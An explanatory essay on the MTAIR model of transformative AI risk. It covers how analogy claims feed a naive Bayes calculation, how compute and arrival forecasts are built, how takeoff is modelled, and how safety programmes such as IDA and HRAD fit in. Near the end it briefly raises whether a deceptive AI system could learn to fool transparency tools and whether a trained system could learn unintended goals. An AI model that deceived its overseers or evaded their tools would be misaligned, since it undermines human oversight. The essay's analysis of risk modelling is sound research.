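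|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements easy | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Improvements hard | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If neuroscientists established that the neocortex is uniform, only the left-hand column would remain possible, and the probability of easy improvements would be 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If they established that it is not uniform, the probability would be 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40.

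The likelihoods express how relevant the claim is to HLMI. Someone who thinks brains are no guide to AI would enter equal likelihoods, say 0.5 and 0.5, and even certainty about the neocortex would leave the probability at 0.5. Someone who thinks brains are an excellent guide might enter 0.9 and 0.1, and the same certainty would then raise the probability to 0.9.

The team wanted this separation because people are often much surer of a claim than of its relevance. Specialists can review the evidence on whether intelligence accelerated during hominin evolution, but it is much less certain whether this has any bearing on AI. A single question such as "how strongly does evolution support easy improvements?" would mix the two. Few models of AI catastrophe make such doubts explicit. According to the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), most analyses of catastrophic AI risk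 leave disputes about structure and key quantities to narrative discussion or a set of scenarios.

The likelihoods are hard to obtain, though. In ordinary uses of the method, a program estimates them from past cases. JMP's *Overview of the Naive Bayes Platform* (2025), a guide to a statistics program, describes calculating how probable each feature value is within each class. But we have no record of worlds where intelligence was easy to improve and worlds where it was hard, so we can't count how often brains were uniform in each. An expert has to imagine such worlds and judge what brains would be like in them. The likelihoods therefore behave much like weighting nodes, since they depend on how far the expert trusts an analogy.

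### When the expert is only 70 per cent sure

Nobody has settled whether the neocortex is uniform, so an expert might give the claim a probability of 0.7. The table has no obvious place for that number because its entries already imply a probability of 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. The 0.7 contradicts them unless we treat it as reflecting information obtained after the table was filled in.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for uncertain news of this kind. We work out the answer for each possibility and then average the answers, using the new credence as the weight:

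0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.54.

So an expert's 70 per cent confidence in uniformity raises the probability of easy improvements from 0.50 to 0.54, rather than to 0.60. Someone who gives uniformity only 0.55 but considers it highly relevant, with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, also gets 0.54 (0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1). Although the two agree about AI, a discovery about the brain would change the second person's estimate far more than the first's.

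Rice and Martin did not explain how the Analytica model combined experts' credences with the likelihoods. One method that would suit the software is to make the claim true in 70 per cent of simulated runs, apply the classifier in each run and average the results. With a single claim, this gives the same answer as Jeffrey's rule.

The rule only works if the 0.7 reflects something that the table left out, such as a new experiment. Suppose instead that the expert has always put the probability of a uniform neocortex at 0.7 and has no new evidence. Their likelihoods should then average 0.7, for example 0.8 if improvements are easy and 0.6 if they are hard. If this expert were certain that the neocortex is uniform, their probability that improvements are easy would be 0.40 / 0.70, or about 0.57. If they were certain that it isn't, the probability would be 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33. Weighted by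 0.7 and 0.3, these average exactly 0.50, so the expert's long-held belief doesn't change the answer. Whoever collects the numbers therefore has to ask what the expert knew when choosing each of them.

Jeffrey's rule also assumes that whatever changed an expert's confidence in a claim bears on AI only through that claim. But an expert might have become more confident that the neocortex is uniform because simple neural networks have done well. The model would then count that evidence twice, once under the brain and again under machine learning.

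### Counting one reason twice

Naive Bayes is called "naive" because it assumes that the features are independent within each class. In MTAIR, this means that once we know whether improvements are easy, learning about the neocortex gives no further information about evolution, culture or machine learning. The formula can then multiply the features' individual likelihoods.

Entering the same claim more than once inflates the probability, which is easier to see with odds. Before anyone considers the brain, the odds on easy improvements are 1 to 1. A uniform neocortex multiplies them by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 0.60. If an analyst then enters the same claim again in slightly different words, the odds become 2.25 to 1 and the probability rises to 0.69, even though there is no new evidence. Five entries would raise it to 0.88.

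Claims usually overlap only in part, so the analyst needs likelihoods for the second claim given the first. Suppose that, given a uniform neocortex, a second claim about the brain's simplicity has a probability of 0.8 if improvements are easy and 0.7 if they are hard. Learning that the second claim is true multiplies the odds that improvements are easy by 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14, which raises the probability only from 0.60 to 0.63.

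Several of the module's claims overlap in this way. A small genome can't specify the details of every part of the brain, which is one reason to expect a uniform neocortex. GPT-3 is both an example of rapid progress in machine learning and a striking case of the bitter lesson. If humans have a scaled-up primate brain, that could explain both why intelligence rose so fast in hominins and why the brain's design looks simple. The claims about culture and evolution also overlap, because some of the apparent growth in individual intelligence may have come from people learning from each other.

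Evolution and machine learning may have a deeper overlap. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares evolutionary theory in detail with machine learning that uses large, unstructured networks, and suggests that evolution and intelligence may be equivalent at a higher level. If evolution and machine learning both succeeded because they are the same kind of search, their successes are partly evidence about that search. They would be weaker evidence about HLMI of another type, such as a whole-brain emulation.

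Probability theory can handle dependent evidence if someone supplies the dependencies. Henrion's *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems?* (1986) argued that probabilistic methods appeared to be the best way to do this. The naive version of these methods leaves the dependencies out. The team knew that overlap was a problem in the wider model. In the discussion under Johnston's *Who is working on structured crowd forecasting?* (2021), Manheim wrote that MTAIR's approach helped to split the problem into parts, but that removing duplication and overlap was "still tricky".

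In other fields, people can test how much harm the independence assumption does. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) reports that naive Bayes gets nearly 20 per cent of images wrong on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, whereas a deep-learning model gets 0.21 per cent wrong. Neighbouring pixels aren't independent, and people can see the mistakes because the digits are labelled. MTAIR's users have no labelled cases, so they could get a badly overconfident answer without knowing it. The safest remedy is probably to combine overlapping claims before they reach the classifier. The module already partly does this by grouping claims into areas, but grouping can't remove overlaps between areas.

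### Which way the arrows run

Each likelihood is the probability of a claim given the difficulty of improvements. The arrows in the diagram run the opposite way, from the claims to the difficulty. A textbook drawing of naive Bayes would run them from the difficulty to the claims, because the claims would reflect the difficulty as symptoms reflect a disease.

The team's choice suits Analytica, which only calculates forwards. According to Analytica's documentation, inferring a single disease from symptoms is fairly easy, because the modeller can apply Bayes's rule. MTAIR's modellers could put the rule inside the difficulty node and use the claims as its inputs.

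Older expert systems, which reasoned with if-then rules, also had arrows of this sort. *The Certainty Factor Model* (2016) gives the example of Mr Holmes, who hears from two callers about his burglar alarm. The arrows run from the calls to the alarm and from the alarm to a burglary, because each rule leads from evidence to a hypothesis. Causation runs in the opposite direction, from the burglary to the alarm to the calls.

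Reversing the arrows also changes when the claims about brains and evolution are independent. If we read MTAIR's diagram as an ordinary Bayesian network, they are independent until we learn how hard improvements are. In the classifier, they are connected through the difficulty and become independent once we know it. With likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4 for both claims, learning that the neocortex is uniform raises the probability of the evolutionary claim from 0.50 to 0.52. With likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, it would rise to 0.82. A reader can't tell from the arrows alone that the calculation links the two claims in this way.

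Neither drawing shows what would happen if someone changed a brain. If biologists could give people a uniform neocortex, the result would be no more evidence about AI than a barometer needle forced down by hand is evidence of a storm. In symbols, P(easy | uniform) = 0.60, but P(easy | do(uniform)) = 0.50. The same is true of interventions on evolution or human history.

Machine learning is a special case because it is both an analogy for HLMI and a likely way of building it. Improving today's algorithms may well change future AI, but that effect belongs in the parts of MTAIR about AI progress. The arrow from the analogy represents only the evidence that today's systems provide about later ones.

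### What "ML" refers to

This double role caused a dispute about a node named "ML exhibits easy marginal intelligence improvements". A reader thought the name missed the real disagreement and proposed asking whether one big insight, or at most a handful, leads to HLMI and beyond, and if so, whether anyone has found it yet. Someone who answers yes to both questions would expect today's machine learning to improve easily, while someone who thinks the insight exists but hasn't been found would call today's methods a dead end, "like getting to the moon by climbing bigger trees". Both would still have reason to expect a fast takeoff.

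A team member mostly agreed and said that later parts of the model would cover breakthroughs in more detail. The team had not named the node after a big breakthrough because improvements could be easy for other reasons. For example, some people expect a "missing gear", a minor change, such as a small adjustment to training, that produces an enormous jump in ability. The reader then suggested that the team at least specify whether "ML" meant today's algorithms, whatever algorithms HLMI will use, or all machine-learning algorithms.

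Nobody answered that suggestion directly. But in a nearby exchange about GPT-3, a team member explained that the argument was about the general property of being a simple model that learns from data, rather than a complex collection of specialised modules. The module on paths to HLMI was meant to cover whether HLMI would resemble current machine learning. This suggests that the team meant today's systems, as an analogy.

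The calculation depends heavily on what "ML" means. If it means the algorithms in HLMI, the node is almost equivalent to the output it is supposed to support. Its likelihoods would be close to 1 and 0, so if an expert entered 0.7 for the node, Jeffrey's rule would give about 0.7 for the output, whatever the other analogies had contributed. If "ML" means all machine-learning algorithms, a single old method that stopped improving would make the claim false.

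Even the reading the team seems to have intended gives the wrong result for someone who thinks the big insight is still to come. This person expects improvements to be easy once somebody finds the insight, but would say that today's machine learning does not improve easily. With likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4, the classifier would then lower the probability of easy improvements at HLMI from 0.50 to 0.40. To prevent this, they would have to enter equal likelihoods, which amounts to saying that today's machine learning is no guide to HLMI.

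## How forecasts of arrival and takeoff mix physical quantities with trust in methods

The MTAIR team's forecast of when HLMI will arrive starts from something people can measure, the computing power that a single project could use in a given year. The Hardware Progression module calculates it with one division:

compute available = project budget ÷ cost per unit of compute.

Both quantities vary by year. For example, to use invented round numbers, a project with $1 billion that can buy 10¹⁷ calculations per dollar can perform 10²⁶ calculations. The next module compares this total with estimates of what HLMI would need. Those estimates depend on claims about intelligence and on how much the analyst trusts each forecasting method.

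### What a project could afford

The cost calculation starts from the current price of compute, which keeps falling as long as manufacturers fit more transistors onto flat silicon chips. The team called this trend Moore's law, using the term loosely for roughly exponential growth. One node represents the rate of improvement, and another represents the year the trend ends. After that year, the price may fall at a different rate, perhaps because of three-dimensional chips, optical computing or hardware that AI has helped to design. Some forecasters expect prices to fall at least as fast as they did under Moore's law, while others expect them to almost stop falling.

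The model can end this later improvement in two ways. One is a fixed chance each year that it stops. If that chance is 5 per cent, the probability that prices are still falling after ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The other is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. This limit caps progress unless engineers use reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits.

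The budget starts in 2021 at the cost of the most expensive AI project up to then. It may keep rising quickly for some years, and after that it grows with the world economy. If companies race to HLMI, the budget rises to about the share of world output that technology firms spend on research and development. If a government launches a large project, it rises to about 1 per cent of the richest country's output, in line with the Apollo and Manhattan projects. The team left out budget cuts because it expected spending to recover before HLMI arrived.

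Nearly all of these are state nodes, and most of the arrows run from causes to effects. A budget ten times larger buys about ten times as much compute, whether an analyst learns of the money or a government decides to provide it. Someone could therefore use this module to ask what a government project would change, which is much harder with the module on analogies. Landauer's limit is an exception because no decision can alter a law of physics, though whether anyone builds a reversible computer is a state.

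It is less clear how much the details matter to people's forecasts. In the discussion of the module, a team member doubted that the exact future of Moore's law was a crux for anyone. The reply was that few people would put it that way, but some expect progress after Moore's law to be less than a fifth as fast. If hardware is holding HLMI back, a few years more or less of Moore's law could change their timelines a great deal.

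### Seven routes to one date

The arrival-date module, AI Progression & Requirements, contains a detailed model of separate routes to HLMI. Each needs enough hardware and the right software.

| Route | Hardware it needs | Software or knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithms | Enough to repeat evolution, less whatever engineers can save | An environment that selects for general intelligence |
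| Current deep learning with ordinary advances | A weighted mix of five estimates, reduced by better algorithms | Enough data of the right kind |
| Deep learning combined with hand-designed symbolic methods | The deep-learning requirement, adjusted up or down | Workable symbolic methods |
| Methods based on cognitive science | An estimate from one human childhood | An understanding of how the mind learns |
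| Whole-brain emulation | Depends on how finely the brain must be simulated | Brain scans, neuroscience and a simulated body |
| Brain-like hardware or components in a new arrangement | An estimate from one human childhood | Some of the neuroscience that emulation needs |
| Anything else | No separate estimate | A new method that works |

For the last route, the team counted six known approaches in the 65 years since 1956, when the field of AI arguably began. That suggests a 9 per cent chance each year that somebody develops another, though the team questioned the assumption that each year's chance is independent.

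A route succeeds on the later of its hardware and software dates, and HLMI arrives when the first route succeeds. Both steps can distort the forecast. Suppose three routes would each succeed in 2050, but each estimate is equally likely to be ten years too early or ten years too late. If the errors are independent, there is a 7/8 chance (1 − 0.5³) that at least one estimate is 2040. The earliest estimate therefore averages about 2042, even though the individual estimates average 2050.

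The AND step has the opposite effect. If a route needs hardware and software that will both really be ready in 2050, and the estimates have the same kind of errors, the later estimate averages 2055. The final date averages about 2048 with three such routes and about 2043 with seven. The team pointed out both biases but corrected neither, because it didn't know which was larger. The example suggests that the answer depends on the number of routes and on whether their errors are independent. If every estimate erred in the same direction at once, both biases would disappear.

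Dependence also matters when the estimates are right. Suppose that three routes each have a 20 per cent chance of producing HLMI by some date. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.49.

If three routes each have a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49 per cent if they are independent and 20 per cent if they all succeed or fail together. Real routes probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that each has a 35 per cent chance if intelligence is easy to improve and a 5 per cent chance if it is hard, and that the two cases are equally likely. Each route still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.65³) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.95³), or 43 per cent.

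MTAIR can represent this kind of dependence wherever routes share a node. Almost all of them depend on the available compute and the difficulty of further improvements. The hard paths hypothesis, that few environments straightforwardly select for general intelligence, affects both evolutionary algorithms and deep learning. In each run of the simulation, every route that shares a node uses the same value for it. But the routes have no common node for a political ban on advanced AI. Only whole-brain emulation has a node for legal and social barriers, which the team added because many people find emulation disturbing. A user who thinks governments might stop all the routes at once would have to add that possibility, or the model will overstate the chance that at least one succeeds.

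### Five guesses at how much compute is enough

For deep learning, the team estimated the compute needed to train HLMI from five "anchors". Four came, with minor changes, from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The human lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 86 billion neurons by the compute each performs in a year and by 18 years, then by a factor for what evolution has already built into a newborn. The evolutionary anchor adds up the equivalent compute over evolution from the first neurons to humans, including the compute needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. It then adjusts for engineers working faster than evolution did, and for the possibility that intelligence evolved on Earth by luck.

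Two more anchors estimate the compute needed to train a neural network of a certain size. One sets the number of adjustable parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, and the other sizes the network so that running it takes about as much compute as the brain uses. The team itself added an extrapolation of how the scores of current systems rise with compute.

The model combines the anchors using weights that depend on claims from the module on analogies. If neuroscience suggests that the brain's design is simple, the human lifetime anchor gets more weight. If intelligence is easy to improve, all the lower anchors get more weight. A claim about the brain can therefore change the trust placed in a comparison, which changes the estimated amount of compute and, in turn, the arrival date.

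The method of combining the anchors matters too, because they differ by many orders of magnitude. If one anchor gives 10²⁸ calculations, another gives 10³⁶, and both have equal weight, their ordinary average is 5 × 10³⁵, and the smaller anchor has almost no effect on it. Averaging the exponents instead gives 10³², which is 5,000 times less. If the compute a project can afford grows fourfold a year, it reaches the lower average about six years before the higher one.

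Users can also express the same opinion in several ways. Someone who thinks that current deep learning can't scale to HLMI could accept the hard paths hypothesis because they think nobody will assemble the right training data. They could instead give most of the weight to the evolutionary anchor and enter a very large factor for evolution's luck. Both choices delay HLMI through deep learning, but the hard paths hypothesis also affects other parts of the model, including the number of remaining breakthroughs.

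Cotra's 2020 report had a median arrival date of around 2050, but progress has since been faster than it assumed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, noted that newer trend data move the central estimates of models like Cotra's to around 2030.

### Weighing one forecasting method against another

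Besides using the routes, the team planned to forecast HLMI by analogy with other developments and by extrapolating progress in AI and automation.

The analogies follow a method of Tom Davidson's, also from Open Philanthropy. They start from how often comparable efforts succeed, then lower the chance for each year in which people have tried and failed to build HLMI. The chance of success in a given year is

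P = 1 / (Y + m),

where Y is the number of years people have already tried, and m is larger if success is rarer among the comparable efforts. One comparison is with ambitious scientific projects. To illustrate the method, the team used nuclear energy and the internet, which succeeded, and a cure for cancer, which has not. Two successes in about 88 years of combined effort give a rate of 2.3 per cent a year and an m of 44. Researchers had been pursuing HLMI for 66 years by 2022, so its chance of arriving that year was 1/110, or 0.9 per cent. The other comparison is with the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, and it gave 0.3 per cent.

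If we continue both calculations for thirty years from 2022, the chance of HLMI is 22 per cent with the scientific projects as the reference class and 8 per cent with the revolutions. The difference comes entirely from the choice of reference class. Manheim therefore listed doubt about the right choice among the meta-uncertainties in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*.

Extrapolation involves a similar choice. The model can project the rate of automation forward until it reaches 100 per cent, or project when AI will reach human level in each of its subfields. The second method requires someone to decide how many subfields are enough. If all of them have to reach human level, the subfield with the latest projected date determines the forecast. If half are enough, the AI that exists by the forecast date may not be HLMI.

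The team combined the three methods with a weighted average. Suppose that the model of separate routes gives a 60 per cent chance of HLMI by some date, the analogies give 20 per cent and extrapolation gives 40 per cent. If their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the combined forecast is

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.45.

The team planned to base the weights on how well each kind of method had worked for other technologies. That record would be evidence about forecasting rather than about AI.

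This affects how to read a sensitivity test, which changes one input to see how far the output moves. If the weights change to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the forecast rises from 45 to 54 per cent. The nine-point rise shows how much the forecast depends on trust in the detailed model, not the effect of any action. A similar test on the project budget would estimate the effect of extra money. The size of the rise also depends on how far the methods disagree. If all three gave 45 per cent, changing the weights would not change the forecast, even if the analyst had no idea which method was best.

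The weights also caused a practical problem. The team expected the simulation to choose one method at random in each run, in proportion to its weight. But only the model of separate routes specifies which kind of HLMI arrives first, and later modules need that information. With the weights above, half of the simulated histories would leave the kind of HLMI unspecified. The team asked readers how to fill the gap. One option would be to run the model of separate routes every time and take the kind of HLMI from it, even when another method supplies the date. But a run might then combine a date of 2035 with a technology that this model puts at 2060 or later.

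MTAIR's later, smaller model has the same kind of weight. Martin and colleagues let users choose how much to trust its chain of six propositions compared with broader arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions about technology. A value of 3 makes the chain count three times as much. Participants at a workshop on the model recommended equal weights. If the chain gave a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and the broader arguments gave 2 per cent, changing the weights from 3:1 to 1:1 would lower the result from 8 to 6 per cent, even though AI would be no safer.

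Sarma and colleagues advised decision-makers to understand the view of technological change behind each forecast rather than average the forecasts as independent data points. This seems right for someone preparing for several possible futures, since an average of 45 per cent doesn't show whether the methods agree. But a funder who has to choose one budget still needs an overall judgement, and if the weight given to each method is written down, other people can at least challenge it.

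### Evidence from the lack of disruption

After combining the methods, the model can adjust further against very short timelines for users who believe that "if HLMI was close, we'd see more disruption from AI". The adjustment is less likely to apply if progress may come in a sudden jump, because HLMI could then arrive with little warning.

As evidence, this is sound. Suppose that someone gives HLMI a 30 per cent chance of arriving within five years. They think the chance of seeing little disruption today is 0.3 if HLMI is that close and 0.8 if it isn't. Little disruption then lowers their probability to

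0.3 × 0.3 / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.14.

Someone who expects a sudden jump might put the chance of little disruption at 0.7 even when HLMI is close. Seeing little disruption then lowers their probability that HLMI is close only to 0.27.

The arrow becomes misleading when policy keeps disruption down. Suppose a government stops companies from replacing staff with AI, and the rule has no effect on research. The economy will look calm whether HLMI is five years away or fifty, so the calm is no longer evidence, and the probability that HLMI is close should stay at 0.30. A user who entered "little disruption" would get 0.14, as if the employment rule had delayed HLMI. In symbols, P(close | little disruption) = 0.14, but P(close | do(little disruption)) = 0.30.

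Disruption can also lag behind capability without any such rule. Sarma and colleagues distinguished when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from when it is widely used and when it affects the economy. Sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after American factories adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster, but liability, regulation and public opposition can all delay its use. The likelihoods in this adjustment therefore depend on law and politics, yet the team's account describes no arrows from either to the adjustment.

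The adjustment could also make the model inconsistent. Here the arrival date depends on the probability of a sudden jump, but in the takeoff part of the model that probability depends on the arrival date. Because the network can't contain loops, the probability needs two separate nodes. A user could enter a high value for one and get a low value for the other.

### How claims become growth rates

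*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarises the main positions on takeoff with four outputs of the model.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden jump around HLMI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth | Accelerating, with no significant doublings on the way | Accelerating, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling every few weeks or months | Doubling over years or longer |
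| Many comparable HLMI systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the model, whether there is a sudden jump depends on the last obstacle to HLMI. If that obstacle is hardware, a jump depends on whether a system with slightly too little compute would be much less capable than HLMI. If it is software, a jump can come from a "missing gear". Whole-brain emulation is a likely example, since 99 per cent of an emulation probably wouldn't have anything like 99 per cent of the abilities. If there is no missing gear, a jump depends on how many breakthroughs are left. Martin and Eth proposed counting up to two major paradigms and nine smaller advances as "few", but had not settled on a definition of a breakthrough.

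In the model, an intelligence explosion through better software requires three results from the module on analogies: no steep rise in difficulty, no nearby limit and no outside bottleneck. A separate hardware route requires that more researchers produce proportionally better hardware, that hardware does not become much harder to improve, and that there is plenty of room for improvement. HLMI could then design hardware that would run many more copies of itself.

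If either route is open, the model makes economic growth roughly hyperbolic, meaning each doubling takes less time than the last. For example, if the economy doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three months, and so on, any number of doublings takes less than two years in total. The formula would give infinite output at two years, so physical limits would have to slow growth before then.

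If neither route is open, the economy moves to a new, faster rate of exponential growth. Martin and Eth based the increase largely on the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, which on their own would suggest that the economy will next double every few days or weeks. Doubling every two weeks would multiply output by about 67 million in a year. The model then adjusts the rate using claims about intelligence. Growth is faster if improvements are easy around HLMI, don't become much harder beyond it, and have no nearby limit, and slower if these claims are false.

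The team planned to express the result as a lognormal distribution, which suits an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. To use invented numbers, the median doubling time might be one month, with about two-thirds of the probability between three days and ten months. Finding that improvements were hard might move the median to one year. But translating "hard" into "twelve times slower" is a judgement, and the number can't be derived from history or the theory of intelligence.

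In a comment under the post, the team acknowledged more gaps. The model treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as roughly one quantity, although they could diverge. For instance, ten times more compute might improve a language model's accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent, exactly on trend, and yet turn a system that writes news articles into one that can run a company. Its economic value would then jump without any jump in the score. Slow politics and regulation could also lengthen the doubling times or cause periods of stagnation while AI itself kept accelerating.

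Growth then affects whether many developers or only a few end up with HLMI. A fast takeoff makes it easier for the leading developer to pull ahead before others can copy its methods, and gives that developer more reason to use its innovations in secret instead of selling them. These arrows are mostly causal again. A policy that made developers share their methods could change the outcome, and the model can represent that effect.

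### The missing feedback

The team admitted that, besides the effect of early AI on economic output, its loop-free network misses the effect of spending on hardware prices. Large orders can lower prices through economies of scale, or raise them if factories can't keep up. Simply dividing the budget by cost is therefore less reliable when a project is large enough to influence the market, as a government project on the scale of Apollo might be.

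These loops matter more now than they did in 2021. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026, the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and the largest technology firms were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. AI systems were also helping with AI research by writing code, designing experiments and reviewing the literature.

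MTAIR includes part of this effect through a node for whether AI will speed up algorithmic progress before HLMI arrives. The user has to estimate the acceleration, because the model doesn't calculate it from the AI systems that exist in each simulated year. Davidson's 2023 model does include this feedback. It uses hardware costs, training efficiency and the rate at which AI can replace human researchers to calculate how quickly progress accelerates. Under many assumptions, AI goes from slightly speeding up research to doing all of it in only a few years. But this result depends heavily on the assumed rate of automation, which is very uncertain.

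A network without loops can represent feedback if the modeller repeats the relevant nodes for every year. AI in 2027 can then affect the budget in 2028, which affects AI in 2028, and no arrow points back in time. The repeated nodes make the diagram much larger.

MTAIR's takeoff module reduces the most important loop in the debate, AI that improves AI, to a yes-or-no output. This can give the wrong answer when hardware and software improve together, a possibility the team noted in a comment but left out of the model. Suppose each unit of improvement in AI leads to another 0.6 units through better software and 0.6 through better hardware. With software alone, the gains shrink each round and add up to 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5 units. Hardware alone gives the same total. With both, each round is 1.2 times as large as the one before, so progress keeps accelerating. The model would still return "no",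 because it evaluates the two routes separately and neither leads to an explosion by itself.

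## How safety research connects to catastrophe in the model

Safety research has to produce a usable method before HLMI arrives, or at least before it becomes too capable to correct. The MTAIR team modelled several research programmes and how their success or failure would change the risk of catastrophe. The team described this part of the model as much more of a work in progress than the others, partly because many programmes had no clear published account of how their results would make AI safer.

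### Three conditions for one programme

The most detailed example is Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA), Christiano's proposal for training AI that is more capable than its overseers. In the amplification step, a person works with several copies of an AI assistant on problems that none of them could solve alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new assistant to reproduce the group's answers quickly. They repeat both steps with each new assistant.

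In MTAIR, IDA research succeeds if it yields a clear, vetted procedure for aligning the intentions of an actual HLMI. The team made this depend on three conditions:

success = (research finishes before HLMI arrives) AND (IDA is competitive) AND (IDA is outer aligned at optimum).

The first condition is that the research is good enough before HLMI arrives. One node gives the year by which it is good enough, which depends on investment and chance. Another node, Extra time, allows for a "fire alarm", an event that convinces people HLMI is near and brings in new ideas or money. The model then compares the research date with the arrival date of HLMI.

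The arrow from investment is causal, because a funder can pay for more researchers, who may then finish sooner. But an analyst who changes the weights on the forecasting methods also changes the model's probability that IDA research finishes in time, without affecting how fast the research goes.

To be competitive, IDA must not be too expensive to train, must perform about as well as rival systems when it runs, and must scale to any level of capability. The first two conditions are states, because engineers could measure training expense and performance and try to improve them. The third is closer to a claim, because it depends on whether a team of aligned agents can always become more capable than its members.

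The last condition, "outer aligned at optimum", means that every system that does as well as possible on the training objective is at least trying to do what its overseer wants. This matters because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise hard for it. The condition is a theoretical claim. A funder can pay researchers to find out whether it is true of a particular objective, or to look for a better objective, but can't change whether it is true of the original one. Even after HLMI is built, observing it might not show whether the condition holds, because real training stops short of the optimum. If the system behaved badly, the cause could be either the objective or incomplete training.

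The model joins the conditions with AND, so research that finishes decades early still fails if the claim about the objective is false. The team was unsure how to represent partial success, such as a programme that misses its goal but produces insights that help another. It was also unsure what IDA would leave unsolved. IDA seems to address outer alignment, so a system trained this way might still learn a different goal from the one its developers specified.

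The team made up a research programme to show what information it needed. The programme had a 5 per cent chance of success within five years and 10 per cent within twenty, rising to 20 and 30 per cent with more resources. The team then asked researchers to describe their own work in the same way. One reader, who studied the safety of brain-like AI, replied that the route to HLMI mattered more than the date. The work would be useful if HLMI used learning algorithms like those of the neocortex, and if nobody built HLMI by another route first. A team member agreed that calendar time was often not the best measure, but the race in the IDA module compares only dates.

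### Debates that would not fit

The team had more trouble with highly reliable agent designs (HRAD), a programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The programme's researchers look for a general theory of how an agent should reason about a world that includes it. Such an agent has to think about itself as a physical system, and it can't know every consequence of its own beliefs. MIRI's supporters considered this work essential, while critics thought other approaches were more promising.

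In *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020), Issa Rice, writing as riceissa, tried to find the crux of the dispute, which could have been given its own node in the model. Rice concluded that people didn't agree on what they were disagreeing about, and so described three "worlds", each with its own argument for HRAD and its own crux.

| World | What the research would provide | What critics deny |
|---|---|---|
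| 1 | Less confusion about agency, even without a precise theory | That an imprecise theory can help to align real systems |
| 2 | A theory precise enough to build an agent from the ground up | That such a theory exists, or that it would help in practice |
| 3 | A theory that predicts the behaviour of any agent, including opaque machine-learning systems | That such a theory exists |

Rice combined them into a logical formula, in which HRAD is the top priority if

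A AND (B OR (C AND D) OR E).

Claim A is that research on making machine-learning systems safe is not promising. B is that an imprecise theory would help, C that a precise theory can be found, D that a precise theory would help, and E that a theory of arbitrary agents can be found. In the worst case, people would have to settle all five claims to resolve the dispute.

A modeller who chose the wrong world could get a very different probability. Suppose that A is true and that the probabilities are 0.2 for B, 0.15 for C and D together, and 0.05 for E. The case for HRAD then has a probability of 0.2 if the debate is only about World 1 and 0.05 if it is only about World 3. If any one of the three arguments is enough and they are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.35.

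Commenters on the post didn't settle which world was the right one. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought World 3 was out of reach while AGI was still a new technology. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, replied that he was mainly working towards a theory of arbitrary agents. Richard Ngo, who had criticised HRAD, said that a couple of times he had later found that his criticism missed the researchers' cruxes. Manheim disagreed with part of Rice's distinction between precise and imprecise theories.

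Ngo named the wider debate in 2018, using "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence is more like momentum, which physicists can define exactly, than like evolutionary fitness. People disagree about what exactly is in dispute, which is why Rice's wiki page on the debate is titled *Something like realism about rationality*.

Rice's worlds also mix the merits of HRAD with facts about the people arguing over it. Being "in World 2" means the World 2 argument is the one that motivates MIRI's researchers. A node for this would describe a debate, and its value shouldn't affect whether HRAD prevents a catastrophe, which depends only on the claims in the formula.

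The post later became a paper, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022). Rice and Manheim added a weaker argument that HRAD has some value even if it isn't the top priority, but left it out of their final diagram because it supports a different conclusion. They also reported researcher Wei Dai's worry that HRAD could do net harm by helping people build advanced AI sooner. Including this effect in MTAIR would require an arrow from safety research to the arrival date of HLMI, and the team described no such arrow. With that arrow, more investment could make a safety programme finish sooner but still too late, because HLMI could arrive sooner too.

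MTAIR itself used a much simpler substitute for the HRAD debate, consisting of a race like the one for IDA and two nodes for whether the research can succeed at all and how difficult it is. Users can get a probability from this. But the map was meant to help people find the source of their disagreements, and two people who disagree about HRAD would probably not find it there.

Transparency research, which tries to make the inner workings of AI systems understandable to people, posed a different problem because its tools could help several programmes at once, while MTAIR gives each programme a largely separate path to safer HLMI. Developers could use the tools to give better feedback during training, or to inspect a finished system and use what they learn to improve the training. The team put some transparency nodes in the learned-optimisation module but hadn't found a way to include most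 of the debate. Open questions included whether tools can keep up as models grow, whether tools made for image models work on language models, and whether a deceptive system could learn to fool them.

Separate paths can make a set of programmes look safer than it is. Dung and Mai point out in their analysis of how alignment techniques fail that several layers of protection are useful only to the extent that they don't all fail together. Suppose that two programmes each have a 50 per cent chance of failing. If they are independent, both fail 25 per cent of the time. But if both rely on transparency tools that have a 50 per cent chance of working, and each programme has a 20 per cent chance of failing when the tools work and an 80 per cent chance when they don't, both fail 34 per cent of the time.

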